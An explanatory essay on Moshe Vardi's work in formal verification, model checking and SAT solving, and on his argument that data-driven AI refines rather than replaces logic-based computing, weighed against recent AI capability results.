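# Moshe Vardi on logic, formal verification and trustworthy AI

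## Formal verification and Vardi's part in it

Moshe Vardi is a computer scientist at Rice University who has spent his career using mathematical logic to describe computing systems and check them for errors. In the IEEE Computer Society's *Finding the Beauty in Computer Science and Engineering* (2025), an interview for his Computer Pioneer Award, he calls the computer an "idiot savant" that long needed its instructions in an unambiguous language. He also argues that machine learning adds to this logical tradition without replacing it. He supports this with the history of formal verification, a field that looked nearly hopeless around 1980.

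### What verification proves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its model allows. A test gives evidence only about the inputs the tester chose. Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, gives the example of a routine that sorts records. One can prove that the output contains exactly the input records, and prove separately that they are in order. He relies on testing to check whether the routine meets a real-time deadline on a particular machine.

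Testing is least reliable when several processes run at once. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and an error may show up in only one of them. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi repeats an older warning that a concurrent program can "withstand very careful scrutiny without revealing its errors".

People can write a proof of correctness and run it through a proof checker, a program that accepts only steps that follow from fixed rules. Model checking, the branch of formal verification in which Vardi became well known, automates the whole process by having a program search all behaviours of a system model for one that breaks the specification.

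The system model lists the states the system can be in, the states it can start in, which state may follow which, and which basic facts hold in each ("a request is pending"). A run is an infinite path through these states, because a chip or an operating system should keep going indefinitely. The specification is the exact statement, in a formal language, of what the system must or must not do. For systems that never stop, Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 that this language should be linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not":

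- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step until then.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- G p: p holds now and at every later step.

In linear temporal logic (LTL), "every request is eventually granted" becomes G(request → F grant). A system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and separately Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, introduced model checking in 1981 and 1982, using logics in which time branches. Vardi's best-known contribution is a model-checking method for LTL.

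### The automata method

An arbiter is a circuit that decides when a device may use a shared resource such as a memory bus. An arbiter for a single device needs only three states: *idle*, when there is no request; *waiting*, when a request is pending; and *granted*, when the device has the bus. The arbiter can stay idle or move to waiting, and it returns to idle from granted. From waiting, it can move to granted or stay there for another step, which seems harmless because the bus may be busy.

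Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, turned the problem of checking such a system into a question about automata, simple machines that read a sequence symbol by symbol and accept or reject it. An infinite run has no last state, so acceptance cannot depend on where the machine ends up. A Büchi automaton, which the logician Richard Büchi introduced in 1962, accepts an infinite run if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading the run. Vardi's tutorial illustrates this with a green light that is on whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. The automaton accepts if the light comes on infinitely many times.

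The method then goes as follows.

1. Negate the specification. The negation of G(request → F grant) is F(request ∧ G ¬grant): at some step there is a request, and from that step on there is never a grant.
2. Build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs with this fault. Two states suffice here. The automaton starts in q0 and may stay there whatever it reads. On a step with a request and no grant, it may instead move to q1, the accepting state. It stays in q1 as long as no grant comes, and if one does come it has no move left.
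3. Combine the automaton with the system, so that the two move in step. Each combined state is a pair such as (waiting, q0), and the arbiter yields six pairs.
4. Search the pairs for an accepting cycle: a pair containing q1 that the system can reach from the start and then reach again from itself.

For the arbiter, the search goes from (idle, q0) to (waiting, q0) and then to (waiting, q1), where the loop in the waiting state leads back to (waiting, q1). The counterexample is the run that goes from idle to waiting and waits for ever. *Automata and LTL Model Checking* (Könighofer, 2023) explains that the method returns counterexamples in this form, with a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats without end. No test could have shown this fault, since after a thousand steps of waiting the grant might still come at step 1,001.

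Suppose the engineer removes the loop, so that waiting always leads straight to granted. Then (waiting, q1) leads only to (granted, q1), where the automaton is stuck. The search covers every pair and finds no accepting cycle, which proves that every run meets the requirement. The engineer could instead keep the loop and add a fairness assumption, which makes the model checker ignore runs in which the bus stays busy forever. This is legitimate only if the real bus never stays busy forever.

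Step 1 is clever because it negates the specification before building an automaton, and negating a formula adds only one symbol. A more obvious approach would build an automaton for the specification itself and check that it accepts every run of the system. That check requires a second automaton that accepts exactly the runs the first rejects, and the second can be exponentially larger.

For a model of size m and a formula of length n, the automaton has up to 2^O(n) states and the check takes time m·2^O(n), which is linear in the size of the model and exponential in the length of the formula. In *From Löwenheim to PSL and SVA*, his account of the field, Vardi gives the usual defence of that exponent, that the formulas people check are short. The arbiter's requirement has a handful of symbols, whereas the model of a real chip is enormous. Orna Lichtenstein and Pnueli had reached the same bound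 in 1985 by a more intricate procedure, so the automata's contribution was a simpler method, with one translation followed by an ordinary graph search.

In practice the linear factor is the bigger problem, because a circuit with only 30 one-bit memory cells can have over a billion states. Specialists call this state explosion. The method became practical only after more than a decade of further work, including symbolic techniques that handle huge sets of states together. By 1995 two tools, Spin and Cadence's SMV, implemented the method.

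### From a rejected paper to an IEEE standard

Vardi and Pierre Wolper first submitted the paper to a conference in 1985. Vardi told the IEEE Computer Society that the reviewers rejected it because it looked very simple and not significant enough. He and Wolper then added a section that was "kind of complicated", and the first Logic in Computer Science conference accepted the paper in 1986. Vardi says nobody reads that section today. The same conference series gave the paper its Test-of-Time Award in 2006.

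Intel's interest began separately. Robert Kurshan, who had independently developed a similar automata method, ran a successful feasibility study at the company's design centre in Haifa in 1990, and by 1995 several Intel projects used model checking. Vardi joined in 1997 to help design a new specification language. According to Vardi, the team soon concluded that LTL was too weak for industrial use. It cannot express, for example, that a signal holds at every second step and may do anything in between. He offered two stronger logics from the research literature, but Intel rejected both as too hard for validation engineers, who typically knew only basic logic. The solution came in 1998, when an Intel colleague, Avner Landver, asked about regular expressions, the pattern notation that programmers use for searching text. These have the same power as automata on finite sequences, and engineers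 could read them.

The result was ForSpec, which Intel released in 2000. It extended LTL with regular expressions and with direct support for clocks and reset signals, which academic logics had mostly ignored. Accellera, a standards body for chip design, was meanwhile looking for a common language and received proposals from Intel, IBM, Motorola and Verisity. In 2003 it chose IBM's language, Sugar, as the base, for what Vardi describes as business reasons, and added all the main features of ForSpec. IEEE (2005) approved the resulting Property Specification Language (PSL) as standard 1850-2005 in September of that year. PSL's regular expressions also became the core of SystemVerilog Assertions, part of another IEEE standard of the same year. IEEE (2010) issued a revised edition of PSL and in 2021 moved the standard to inactive status, a routine step for standards that go ten years without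 revision.

### Boolean satisfiability

One of the model checkers that Intel built in this period, released in 2000, used a different kind of search. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Vardi, in *A Paradigm Shift in Computer Science?*, the slides of a talk at TU Wien in Vienna in November 2024, gives a small example:

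(¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4) ∧ (x3 ∨ x1 ∨ x4)

Each bracket is a clause, and each clause needs at least one true entry. Setting x1 and x2 to 0 (false) and x3 and x4 to 1 (true) satisfies all three clauses. Four variables have only 16 possible assignments, but for 300 variables the number of assignments has 91 digits.

Model checking reduces to SAT once the engineer fixes a number of steps. The resulting formula has a solution exactly when the system has a run of that length that breaks the specification, and the solution describes that run. For the arbiter, three states are enough to show a fault: idle, waiting, waiting, with the third identical to the second so that the loop can repeat. If no solution exists, the engineer knows only that no fault appears within the chosen length.

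Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 showed that SAT is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check. A method that found solutions for every formula in polynomial time could be used to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, which nobody now knows how to do. Computer scientists commonly believe that no such method exists.

The basic search procedure, DPLL, dates from 1962 and is named after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland. It guesses a value for one variable and works out the consequences. If all entries of a clause but one are false, the remaining one must be true. In Vardi's formula, after the guesses x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the first clause can be true only if x3 = 1, and the other two clauses are then true as well. When a clause is false, DPLL goes back to its latest guess and tries the other value.

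DPLL keeps no record of why it failed. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, show it running into the same conflict several times on a formula with nine variables. In a simpler case, suppose a long formula contains the clauses (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) and (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c). Once a and b are both 1, the first clause forces c = 1, which makes the second false. DPLL then backtracks from b = 1. If it later revises an unrelated guess it made between a and b, it will try b = 1 again and reach the same conflict.

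Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) traces the conflict to its causes and adds a new clause to the formula, here (¬a ∨ ¬b). After that, a = 1 immediately forces b = 0, whatever else the solver has guessed, and the solver can jump back over irrelevant guesses in one step. GRASP introduced this design in 1996. Chaff made it fast in 2001 with lazier bookkeeping and a rule for choosing variables that favours those in recent conflicts. Fichte and colleagues report that CDCL ran up to a hundred times faster than any other approach on model-checking formulas with tens of thousands of variables. When researchers compared twenty-year-old solvers on new machines with modern solvers on twenty-year-old machines, they found that better algorithms had contributed more to the progress since then than better hardware.

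By 2014, Vardi wrote in his editorial *Boolean Satisfiability*, solvers were routinely handling industrial formulas with millions of variables. Satisfiability is still NP-complete, and theorists have constructed families of formulas on which these solvers must take exponential time, but practitioners, he noted, "simply shrug". The solvers evidently exploit some structure in formulas from real designs, but it remained unclear what that structure was. Vardi admitted that the field had no understanding of why its heuristics worked so well, or why they did badly in some areas.

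Vardi's doubt that formal methods are obsolete comes from this history. In 1969 Tony Hoare looked forward to programs, compilers and hardware whose correctness would be mathematically certain. A decade later, as Vardi tells it in *A Logical Revolution*, the case against logic in computing seemed nearly complete. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, even Boolean logic was intractable in the worst case, and Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that program verification was "bound to fail". The theorems still hold, but a tool called Terminator proves that many Microsoft programs halt, because programmers almost never write a loop that stops for a deep reason. Vardi concludes that worst-case complexity "barks, but it does not necessarily bite", meaning that a problem that is intractable in the worst case may still be solvable in practice.

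At TU Wien, Vardi used the same record to argue against the idea that machine learning had overturned computer science. He concluded that progress in automated reasoning had also been revolutionary, and that reports of the demise of formal computer science were greatly exaggerated. The record shows that experts can dismiss the field too early, for reasons that seemed conclusive at the time. It is weaker evidence that formal methods will suit every later kind of system, because model checking succeeded where somebody could write down both a model and a specification.

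### The limit of a proof

A proof covers only the model and the specification that people wrote down. Paulson gives three cases in which the model stops short of the real system. Avra Cohn, who verified the VIPER microprocessor, stated the limits of her own proof because she thought others were overselling it. The proof did not reach the lowest level of the design and left out the initialisation phase. Proofs about TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, generally treat the underlying encryption as perfect, and real TLS has had numerous vulnerabilities. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, list what they assume, including the boot code and the hardware. More effort could shrink some of these gaps but never close them, because any model of hardware only approximates a piece of silicon that can overheat. Paulson therefore still sees a need for testing where a proof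 exists, to check the model.

The specification can also fall short of what people wanted. An arbiter satisfies G(request → F grant) even if it grants the bus at every step, whether or not anyone has asked, or makes each request wait a year. With two devices, an arbiter can eventually grant every request but serve both devices at once and garble their data; ruling that out takes another formula, G ¬(grant1 ∧ grant2). Lecture slides from the University of Oslo's *Verification and specification of parallel systems* warn students that nobody can determine all the properties a system should satisfy, and that an error trace may come from a mistaken specification. A model checker compares two written descriptions, so it cannot detect a requirement missing from both.

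## Does deep learning replace formal models?

Model checking works where somebody can write down a model and a specification. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large data sets, has had its most striking successes on tasks where nobody could do that, such as recognising faces and holding conversations. Vardi calls the older approach model-driven computing and the newer one data-driven computing. He describes the change as a "paradigm glide", in which the new approach refines the old one and leaves it in use. Many people, he says, see it instead as a paradigm shift, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a change in which scientists give up one set of accepted ideas for another.

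### The paradigm-glide argument

Vardi made the case in his Vienna lecture, which he gave on Friday 29 November 2024 at a workshop on digital humanism. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. New scientific theories usually refine old ones and leave them in use.
2. Newtonian mechanics is an example. Physicists have had a deeper theory since Einstein, but engineers still used Newton's to send people to the moon.
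3. Data-driven computing stands to model-driven computing as Einstein's theory stands to Newton's.
4. Data-driven computing therefore refines model-driven computing and does not replace it.

Vardi makes the comparison with Einstein explicit in his abstract for a January 2025 talk, which the DLMPST Commission on Logic Education circulated. He prefers the phrase "paradigm expansion" there.

Premise 1 needs the word "usually" because Vardi accepts that science sometimes discards a theory, and he gives the Earth-centred model of the heavens as an example. The history of science therefore doesn't show which kind of change computing has gone through, so the argument depends on premise 3.

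The Newton example does not settle the matter either, because Vardi and Dhar agree about physics. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, which Vardi quoted in the lecture, Dhar (2024) divides the history of AI into four successive paradigms, but he grants that an old paradigm may coexist with a new one and points out that people still use and teach Newtonian physics. Part of their dispute is therefore about terminology. The rest is about the practical question of whether engineers should still rely on formal models and whether students should still learn to build them.

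The thesis seems to be older than the excitement about language models. *From Model-Driven Computer Science to Data-Driven Computer Science and Back*, an undated set of Vardi's slides whose latest references are from 2015, already contains the moon example and the phrase "paradigm glide". Another example in the slides is testing a circuit that divides 128-bit numbers. The circuit has 2^256 possible pairs of inputs, far too many to try, so engineers write constraints that describe the inputs most likely to cause trouble, and a solver finds inputs that satisfy them.

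Since nobody knows where the errors are, the sample should not favour one region of the solutions over another. UniGen, an algorithm by Vardi and four colleagues, adds random equations to the constraints, and each equation splits the solutions roughly in half, so m equations produce 2^m cells of similar size. The algorithm picks a cell at random and then a solution inside it. It picks each of the κ solutions with a probability within a factor of 1 + ε of 1/κ. Testing by sample thus depends on a logical solver, which makes it a good example of the two styles working together, although random testing is very different from deep learning.

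### Where the comparison with physics fails

Newton's laws are a limiting case of relativity. An object of mass m and speed v has momentum mv according to Newton and mv/√(1 − v²/c²) according to Einstein, where c is the speed of light. The second formula approaches the first as v/c shrinks. For a spacecraft leaving for the moon at about 11 km/s, the two differ by less than one part in a billion. An engineer can use relativity to work out when Newton's laws are safe to use and how large the error will be.

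Logic is not a limiting case of a neural network, although a network can imitate logical operations. A unit that adds two inputs of 0 or 1 and fires when the sum exceeds 1.5 computes "and". Dhar notes that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts connected such units with logic before digital computers existed. But somebody has to choose the threshold. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the data, and it gives engineers no quantity like v/c in relativity that they can make small to ensure that the network obeys the rules of logic, or to bound how far it deviates from them.

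Probability theory would be a better counterpart to relativity, since its rules reduce to those of Boolean logic when every probability is 0 or 1. Vardi may have something similar in mind in the January 2025 abstract, where he proposes joining the two approaches by "making logic more quantitative". However, a trained network's answers to related questions need not follow the rules of probability either.

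The comparison is also wrong about accuracy. Relativity is at least as accurate as Newton's theory everywhere, and people keep Newton's because it is convenient. In computing, the older method is the exact one. A model checker determines whether every run of a model meets the specification, while a neural network generalises from examples and may be wrong. Exactness is a better reason than convenience for keeping formal models, but it applies only where somebody can write the model.

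In other areas, formal models were replaced. Dhar describes the expert systems that dominated AI until the late 1980s, such as Internist, which diagnosed diseases from explicit links between diseases and symptoms. Extracting this knowledge from specialists could take years, and rules that made sense separately often gave unwanted results together. Researchers in language processing similarly hoped to write down all the rules of a language, and language models now converse without anyone having done so. The word "glide" therefore describes the history of language processing rather badly, although it fits chip verification well. Vardi's own standard example of the change is AI's move from logic programming to deep learning.

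### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for the other side in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton found the same pattern in one field after another over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while, and then a more general method that could use more computing power overtook it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that because computation keeps getting cheaper, researchers should work on methods that continue to improve as they get more of it.

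Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki describes the techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki also calls that process less interpretable, which is a concern for people who want guarantees.

Sutton's lesson counts heavily against expert systems but much less against the tools Vardi is known for. Sutton names two methods that scale, learning and search, and a SAT solver is a search program that contains no knowledge of chips. The engineer must supply a specification, but this only describes the goal, much as a chess program needs the rules of chess. The lesson does cast doubt on the idea that adding hand-written rules to a learning system will make it more capable. On Sutton's evidence, a larger system that learned everything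 for itself would probably overtake one with added rules.

Vardi began the Vienna lecture with one exception, AlphaFold, the protein-structure system behind part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its designers built physical and biological knowledge into the learning algorithm. Sutton's argument and Vardi's both generalise from past cases, so the strength of each depends on the choice of cases.

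### Whether scaling had stalled

In the lecture, Vardi replied to Sutton mainly by citing news reports from about two weeks earlier. On 13 November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seeing less progress despite higher costs. Two days later, Reuters reported that labs were looking for new methods as current ones reached their limits. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a vast collection.

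The reports were partly right about pretraining, but they were a poor guide to what AI would soon be able to do. Developers got large gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and from giving models more computation to work through each answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at prediction after pretraining. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

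Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an acceleration around the time these methods arrived. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure used unusual coding tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. These findings are consistent with Sutskever's remark in November 2024 that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

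Pretraining then sped up as well. Researchers usually measure its progress by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the same sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out the reinforcement-learning stage, so finished models did not improve as slowly in the earlier period as these figures suggest.

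Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets OpenAI's data as evidence that pretraining still brings improvements. A pseudonymous commentator, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of research progress at once. If so, the 2024 reports accurately described a temporary difficulty at one company. The slow decline before 2026 fits this account, although gw offers it only as the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. On either reading, the slide no longer works as a reply to Sutton.

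### Altered arithmetic problems

Vardi's other evidence concerned reasoning. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models reason through school arithmetic or match it to problems they have seen. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test that requires only the four basic operations, into templates whose names and numbers could change while the steps stayed the same. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

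The gap between a model's best and worst scores across the sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, both small models. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Most models did better on the original questions than on the typical altered set, possibly because some originals had leaked into their training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

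Gaps of 12 or 15 points between a model's best and worst scores do not by themselves show that changing a name or number confuses it, because chance could produce gaps that large. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a set of 100 will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores on 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points. The expected gap is smaller if some questions are reliably easy.

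In another experiment, whose results are harder to explain away, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell in every model tested, by over 65% in the worst case. Some models still failed after seeing eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause, though others improved considerably.

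Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that pattern matching explains these failures. Vardi's slide quotes one of them, Mehrdad Farajtabar, who said more bluntly that the team had found "no evidence of formal reasoning" and that changing names could alter results by 10%. Vardi added his own example, in which OpenAI's o1-preview was asked how many times in one's life one can subtract 5 from 35. It replied that one can do so only once, because after that the number is 30. This is the stock answer to an old riddle, and the words "in my life" should have ruled it out. The example is a good illustration of matching a question to a familiar one, but one conversation with one model cannot show how often this happens.

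Two years later, pattern matching in any sense that confines a model to solutions it has already seen cannot account for what the best models do. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, had a top score of about 5% when it opened in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

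AI advanced just as quickly in research mathematics. In September 2025 Willison (2025) quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper. Eight months later Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, described how an internal OpenAI model had settled a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs can lie exactly one unit apart, so the number of such pairs would grow only barely faster than n. The model used algebraic number theory to construct sets with n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is about 10^-38. Even this tiny increase refutes the conjecture, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

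In October 2026, Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reported an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof used a completely new construction.

### Capability and reliability

A model that can prove a famous conjecture may still make a mistake because of an irrelevant clause about kiwis. In research, one success among many attempts is enough if somebody can check it. But a person who asks a single question and acts on the answer needs to know how often the model is wrong and whether it flags questions it can't answer.

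Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures the second of these. Its AA-Omniscience test takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often the model guessed instead of answering "I don't know". *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier.

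These percentages leave out the questions a model answers correctly, so they are not overall error rates. On 100 questions, a model that gets 90 right and guesses on 59% of the rest will give about six wrong answers. A model that gets 40 right and guesses on 11% of the rest will give about seven.

The spread between models suggests that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train them, which weakens any claim that neural networks must be unreliable in this way. Still, even the 4% is only a frequency on a particular test. It doesn't guarantee anything about the next question or a different kind of question, whereas a proof covers every case in its formal model. Vardi's case for formal methods rests on that difference, which progress since 2024 has not removed.

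### What Vardi has said since

That progress is also consistent with what Vardi believed about the limits of machines. He and Steffen discuss how far AI might go in *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi*, an interview from about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Vardi calls himself a materialist, says that the brain is a machine, and "wouldn't bet against" reaching human-level intelligence with non-biological technology. He is sceptical of forecasts that a particular number of parameters would be enough, but he admits that two years earlier he would not have expected human-level text so soon, and that very few people did.

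His thesis is therefore about method, and it doesn't limit how intelligent AI can become. Engineers might build a machine as intelligent as a person and still need logic to check what it does. For the same reason, the plateau reports would not have helped his case much even if they had been right, and the absence of a plateau does not show that formal models are obsolete.

In 2026 Vardi was still arguing that scientific paradigms glide and that formal computer science is as important as ever. His column *Whither Computing?*, in the July 2026 issue of Communications of the ACM, is gloomier. He describes meeting 20 doctoral students who were wondering whether they should have gone into computer science. He writes that computing used to disrupt other fields and has now disrupted itself. AI coding agents are transforming software development, he says, and coding, the most fundamental skill his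 field taught, "may not be a viable skill at all".

He does not mention logic or verification in the column. Strictly, he can hold both views, since in his older slides he urged departments to keep teaching algorithms, logic and formal languages, and did not list coding. But if people may soon stop learning a core practice, that looks more like a paradigm shift than anything he conceded in Vienna. In the same issue, Carlos Baquero expects people to inspect AI-written code about as often as they now inspect a compiler's output. He proposes that the AI should supply machine-checkable formal evidence of correctness, which would give formal methods a larger role.

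In an October 2026 interview for the Israeli science site Hayadan, Vardi also admitted that he had wrongly expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs to AI and mathematicians among the last (Blizovsky, 2026). Self-driving cars have advanced more slowly than he expected, while young researchers in mathematical fields are already asking what their place will be. He now advises doctoral students to be flexible, because he cannot say which professions will change first.

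This mistake bears on Vardi's theory of AI, though he does not connect the two. He associates machine learning with quick perception and logic with deliberate reasoning, which suggests that learning systems would master driving before mathematics. Part of the explanation may be that driving requires more reliability, since a failed attempt at a proof does little harm, while a car that misses a stop sign can kill someone.

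## Joining neural networks to logic

Vardi borrows his two kinds of thinking from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and follows rules. Vardi matches machine learning with System 1 and logic with System 2. In Vardi and Steffen's interview, he says that most of the past decade's progress in machine learning was in System 1, and that his own research tries to connect the two. Researchers call the result neurosymbolic AI, meaning systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logical reasoning.

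### Fast and slow thinking

Vardi's example is a driver who recognises a stop sign (System 1) and then decides to stop because that is the rule (System 2). Dividing the work this way is also sensible in AI design. Engineers train a network on examples to recognise the sign because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make one up, but they can write the rule in one line. A car that learned the rule from recordings of human drivers might also learn to pass some signs without fully stopping. If engineers write the rule down, they can use a model checker to prove that the control program brakes whenever the network reports a sign.

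The mapping is only an analogy, so it is weak evidence about how intelligence has to work, and in one respect it counts against joining networks to logic. People do both kinds of thinking with neurons, so the brain is a network that reasons without a separate logic engine. Vardi accepts that engineers need not copy the brain. Early inventors tried flapping wings, he says, but aircraft succeeded with fixed wings and an engine. Human slow thinking is also unreliable. People make mistakes in long division, and they use logical solvers partly to avoid such mistakes.

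Vardi groups language with abstract reasoning as slow thinking, but Kahneman told an AI conference in 2020 that "System 1 certainly knows language", meaning fast thinking, and that System 2, or slow thinking, involves some manipulation of symbols. Kahneman's version fits language models better, because they wrote fluently before they could reason well.

*Graph Neural Networks Meet Neural-Symbolic Computing* (Lamb, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), a survey Vardi co-authored, quotes Kahneman's remark and sorts neurosymbolic systems using a scheme by Henry Kautz. A stop-sign system could follow several of Kautz's designs. A network could detect the sign and pass the symbol "stop sign" to a separate program that applies the rules. Engineers could instead penalize the network during training for breaking the rule. It would then usually obey the rule, but might not always. Or the network could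 learn to do the reasoning itself.

### A network that learns a reasoning task

Vardi helped test whether a neural network can learn to reason about the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman must visit every city once and return home. The decision version asks whether any such route is shorter than a target length C and, like SAT, is NP-complete. In *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems*, Prates, Avelar and colleagues (2018) trained a graph neural network, whose connections follow those of the input graph, to answer yes or no.

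The network keeps a list of 64 numbers for every city and every road. All cities start with the same list, while a road's starting list depends on its length and on C. In each of 32 rounds, every road sends a message to the two cities it joins, and every city sends one to each of its roads. Each city and road then adds up the messages it received and updates its list. At the end, the network computes a vote for each road and averages the votes into a probability of "yes". Training adjusts the cities' starting list and the functions that compute the roads' starting lists, the messages, the updates and the votes. All cities share the same functions, as do all roads, so the network accepts a map of any size.

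For training, the team generated about a million maps of 20 to 40 random points and used Concorde, a conventional solver, to find the lowest possible cost C* for each. They then asked about each map twice, once with a target of 1.02C*, where the right answer is yes, and once with 0.98C*, where it is no. Since both questions concern the same map, the network gains nothing by learning which maps look easy.

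It answered 80% of new questions of this kind correctly. Accuracy rose to 98% when the target was 5% from the optimum and fell to 66% when it was 1% away. With the 2% gap, accuracy also declined on maps of more than 40 cities, reaching 50%, no better than chance, at about 75 cities. Accuracy was also 50% when the team replaced the distances with random numbers that no real map could have.

By trying different targets, the team could use the network to estimate the lowest cost, with an average error of 1.5% on maps like those in training. On two standard test maps of 16 and 22 cities, however, the estimates were 23% and 27% too low, because the network predicted that routes existed at costs below the true minimum.

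Prates and colleagues compared the network with two simple methods that construct routes. The network recognised that a short enough route existed more often than those methods found one. This comparison unfairly favours the network, because it can be wrong that a route exists, whereas a route found by the other methods proves it and can be checked by adding up the distances. The network gives no route, so its user must either trust the answer or solve the problem another way, and its training does not guarantee that it will be right about the next map. NeuroSAT, an earlier network of the same type, does better in this respect because its developers could extract satisfying assignments from it, which are easy to check. It was about 85% accurate on small SAT formulas.

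Lamb and colleagues place graph neural networks in Kautz's simplest category, ordinary deep learning whose inputs and outputs can be symbols. They hoped such networks could develop into systems that do true symbolic reasoning internally. But they wrote that "a tension exists between effective learning and sound reasoning", which might favour hybrid systems.

### Logic with numbers

Vardi has also proposed making logic more quantitative. He does not explain how in the abstract for his January 2025 talk, *Machine Learning and Logic*, but his research papers contain two ways of doing it.

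One is weighted model counting. Suppose that a car must stop if there is a stop sign (x) or somebody on the crossing (y), and that its network gives these independent probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. A SAT solver can report only that "x or y" is satisfiable. A weighted model counter multiplies the probabilities within each assignment and adds up the assignments that make the formula true:

| x | y | Weight | Is "x or y" true? |
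|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | yes |
| true | false | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | yes |
| false | true | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | yes |
| false | false | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | no |

The probability that the car must stop is the total, 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.72. In general, the weighted count of a formula φ is the sum of φ(τ)·W(τ) over all assignments τ, where φ(τ) is 1 if τ satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and W(τ) is the weight of τ. The same method can be used to reason backwards from evidence. If the car must stop, the probability that there is a sign is 0.30/0.72, or about 0.42.

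The arithmetic is exact, but its result depends on the input numbers. If x and y were not independent, the true probability could be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. If the network is overconfident about stop signs, the count will also be wrong.

Counting is also hard. The table doubles in size with every variable, and the problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as SAT. *ADDMC* (Dudek, Phan and Vardi, 2019) avoids building the whole table by eliminating each variable as early as possible. In the example, one can eliminate x first. If y is true, the formula holds whatever x is, and the weights of x sum to 1. If y is false, x must be true, which has weight 0.3. The answer is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. On a large formula, ADDMC does this for one group of clauses at a time and stores the intermediate results as compact diagrams.

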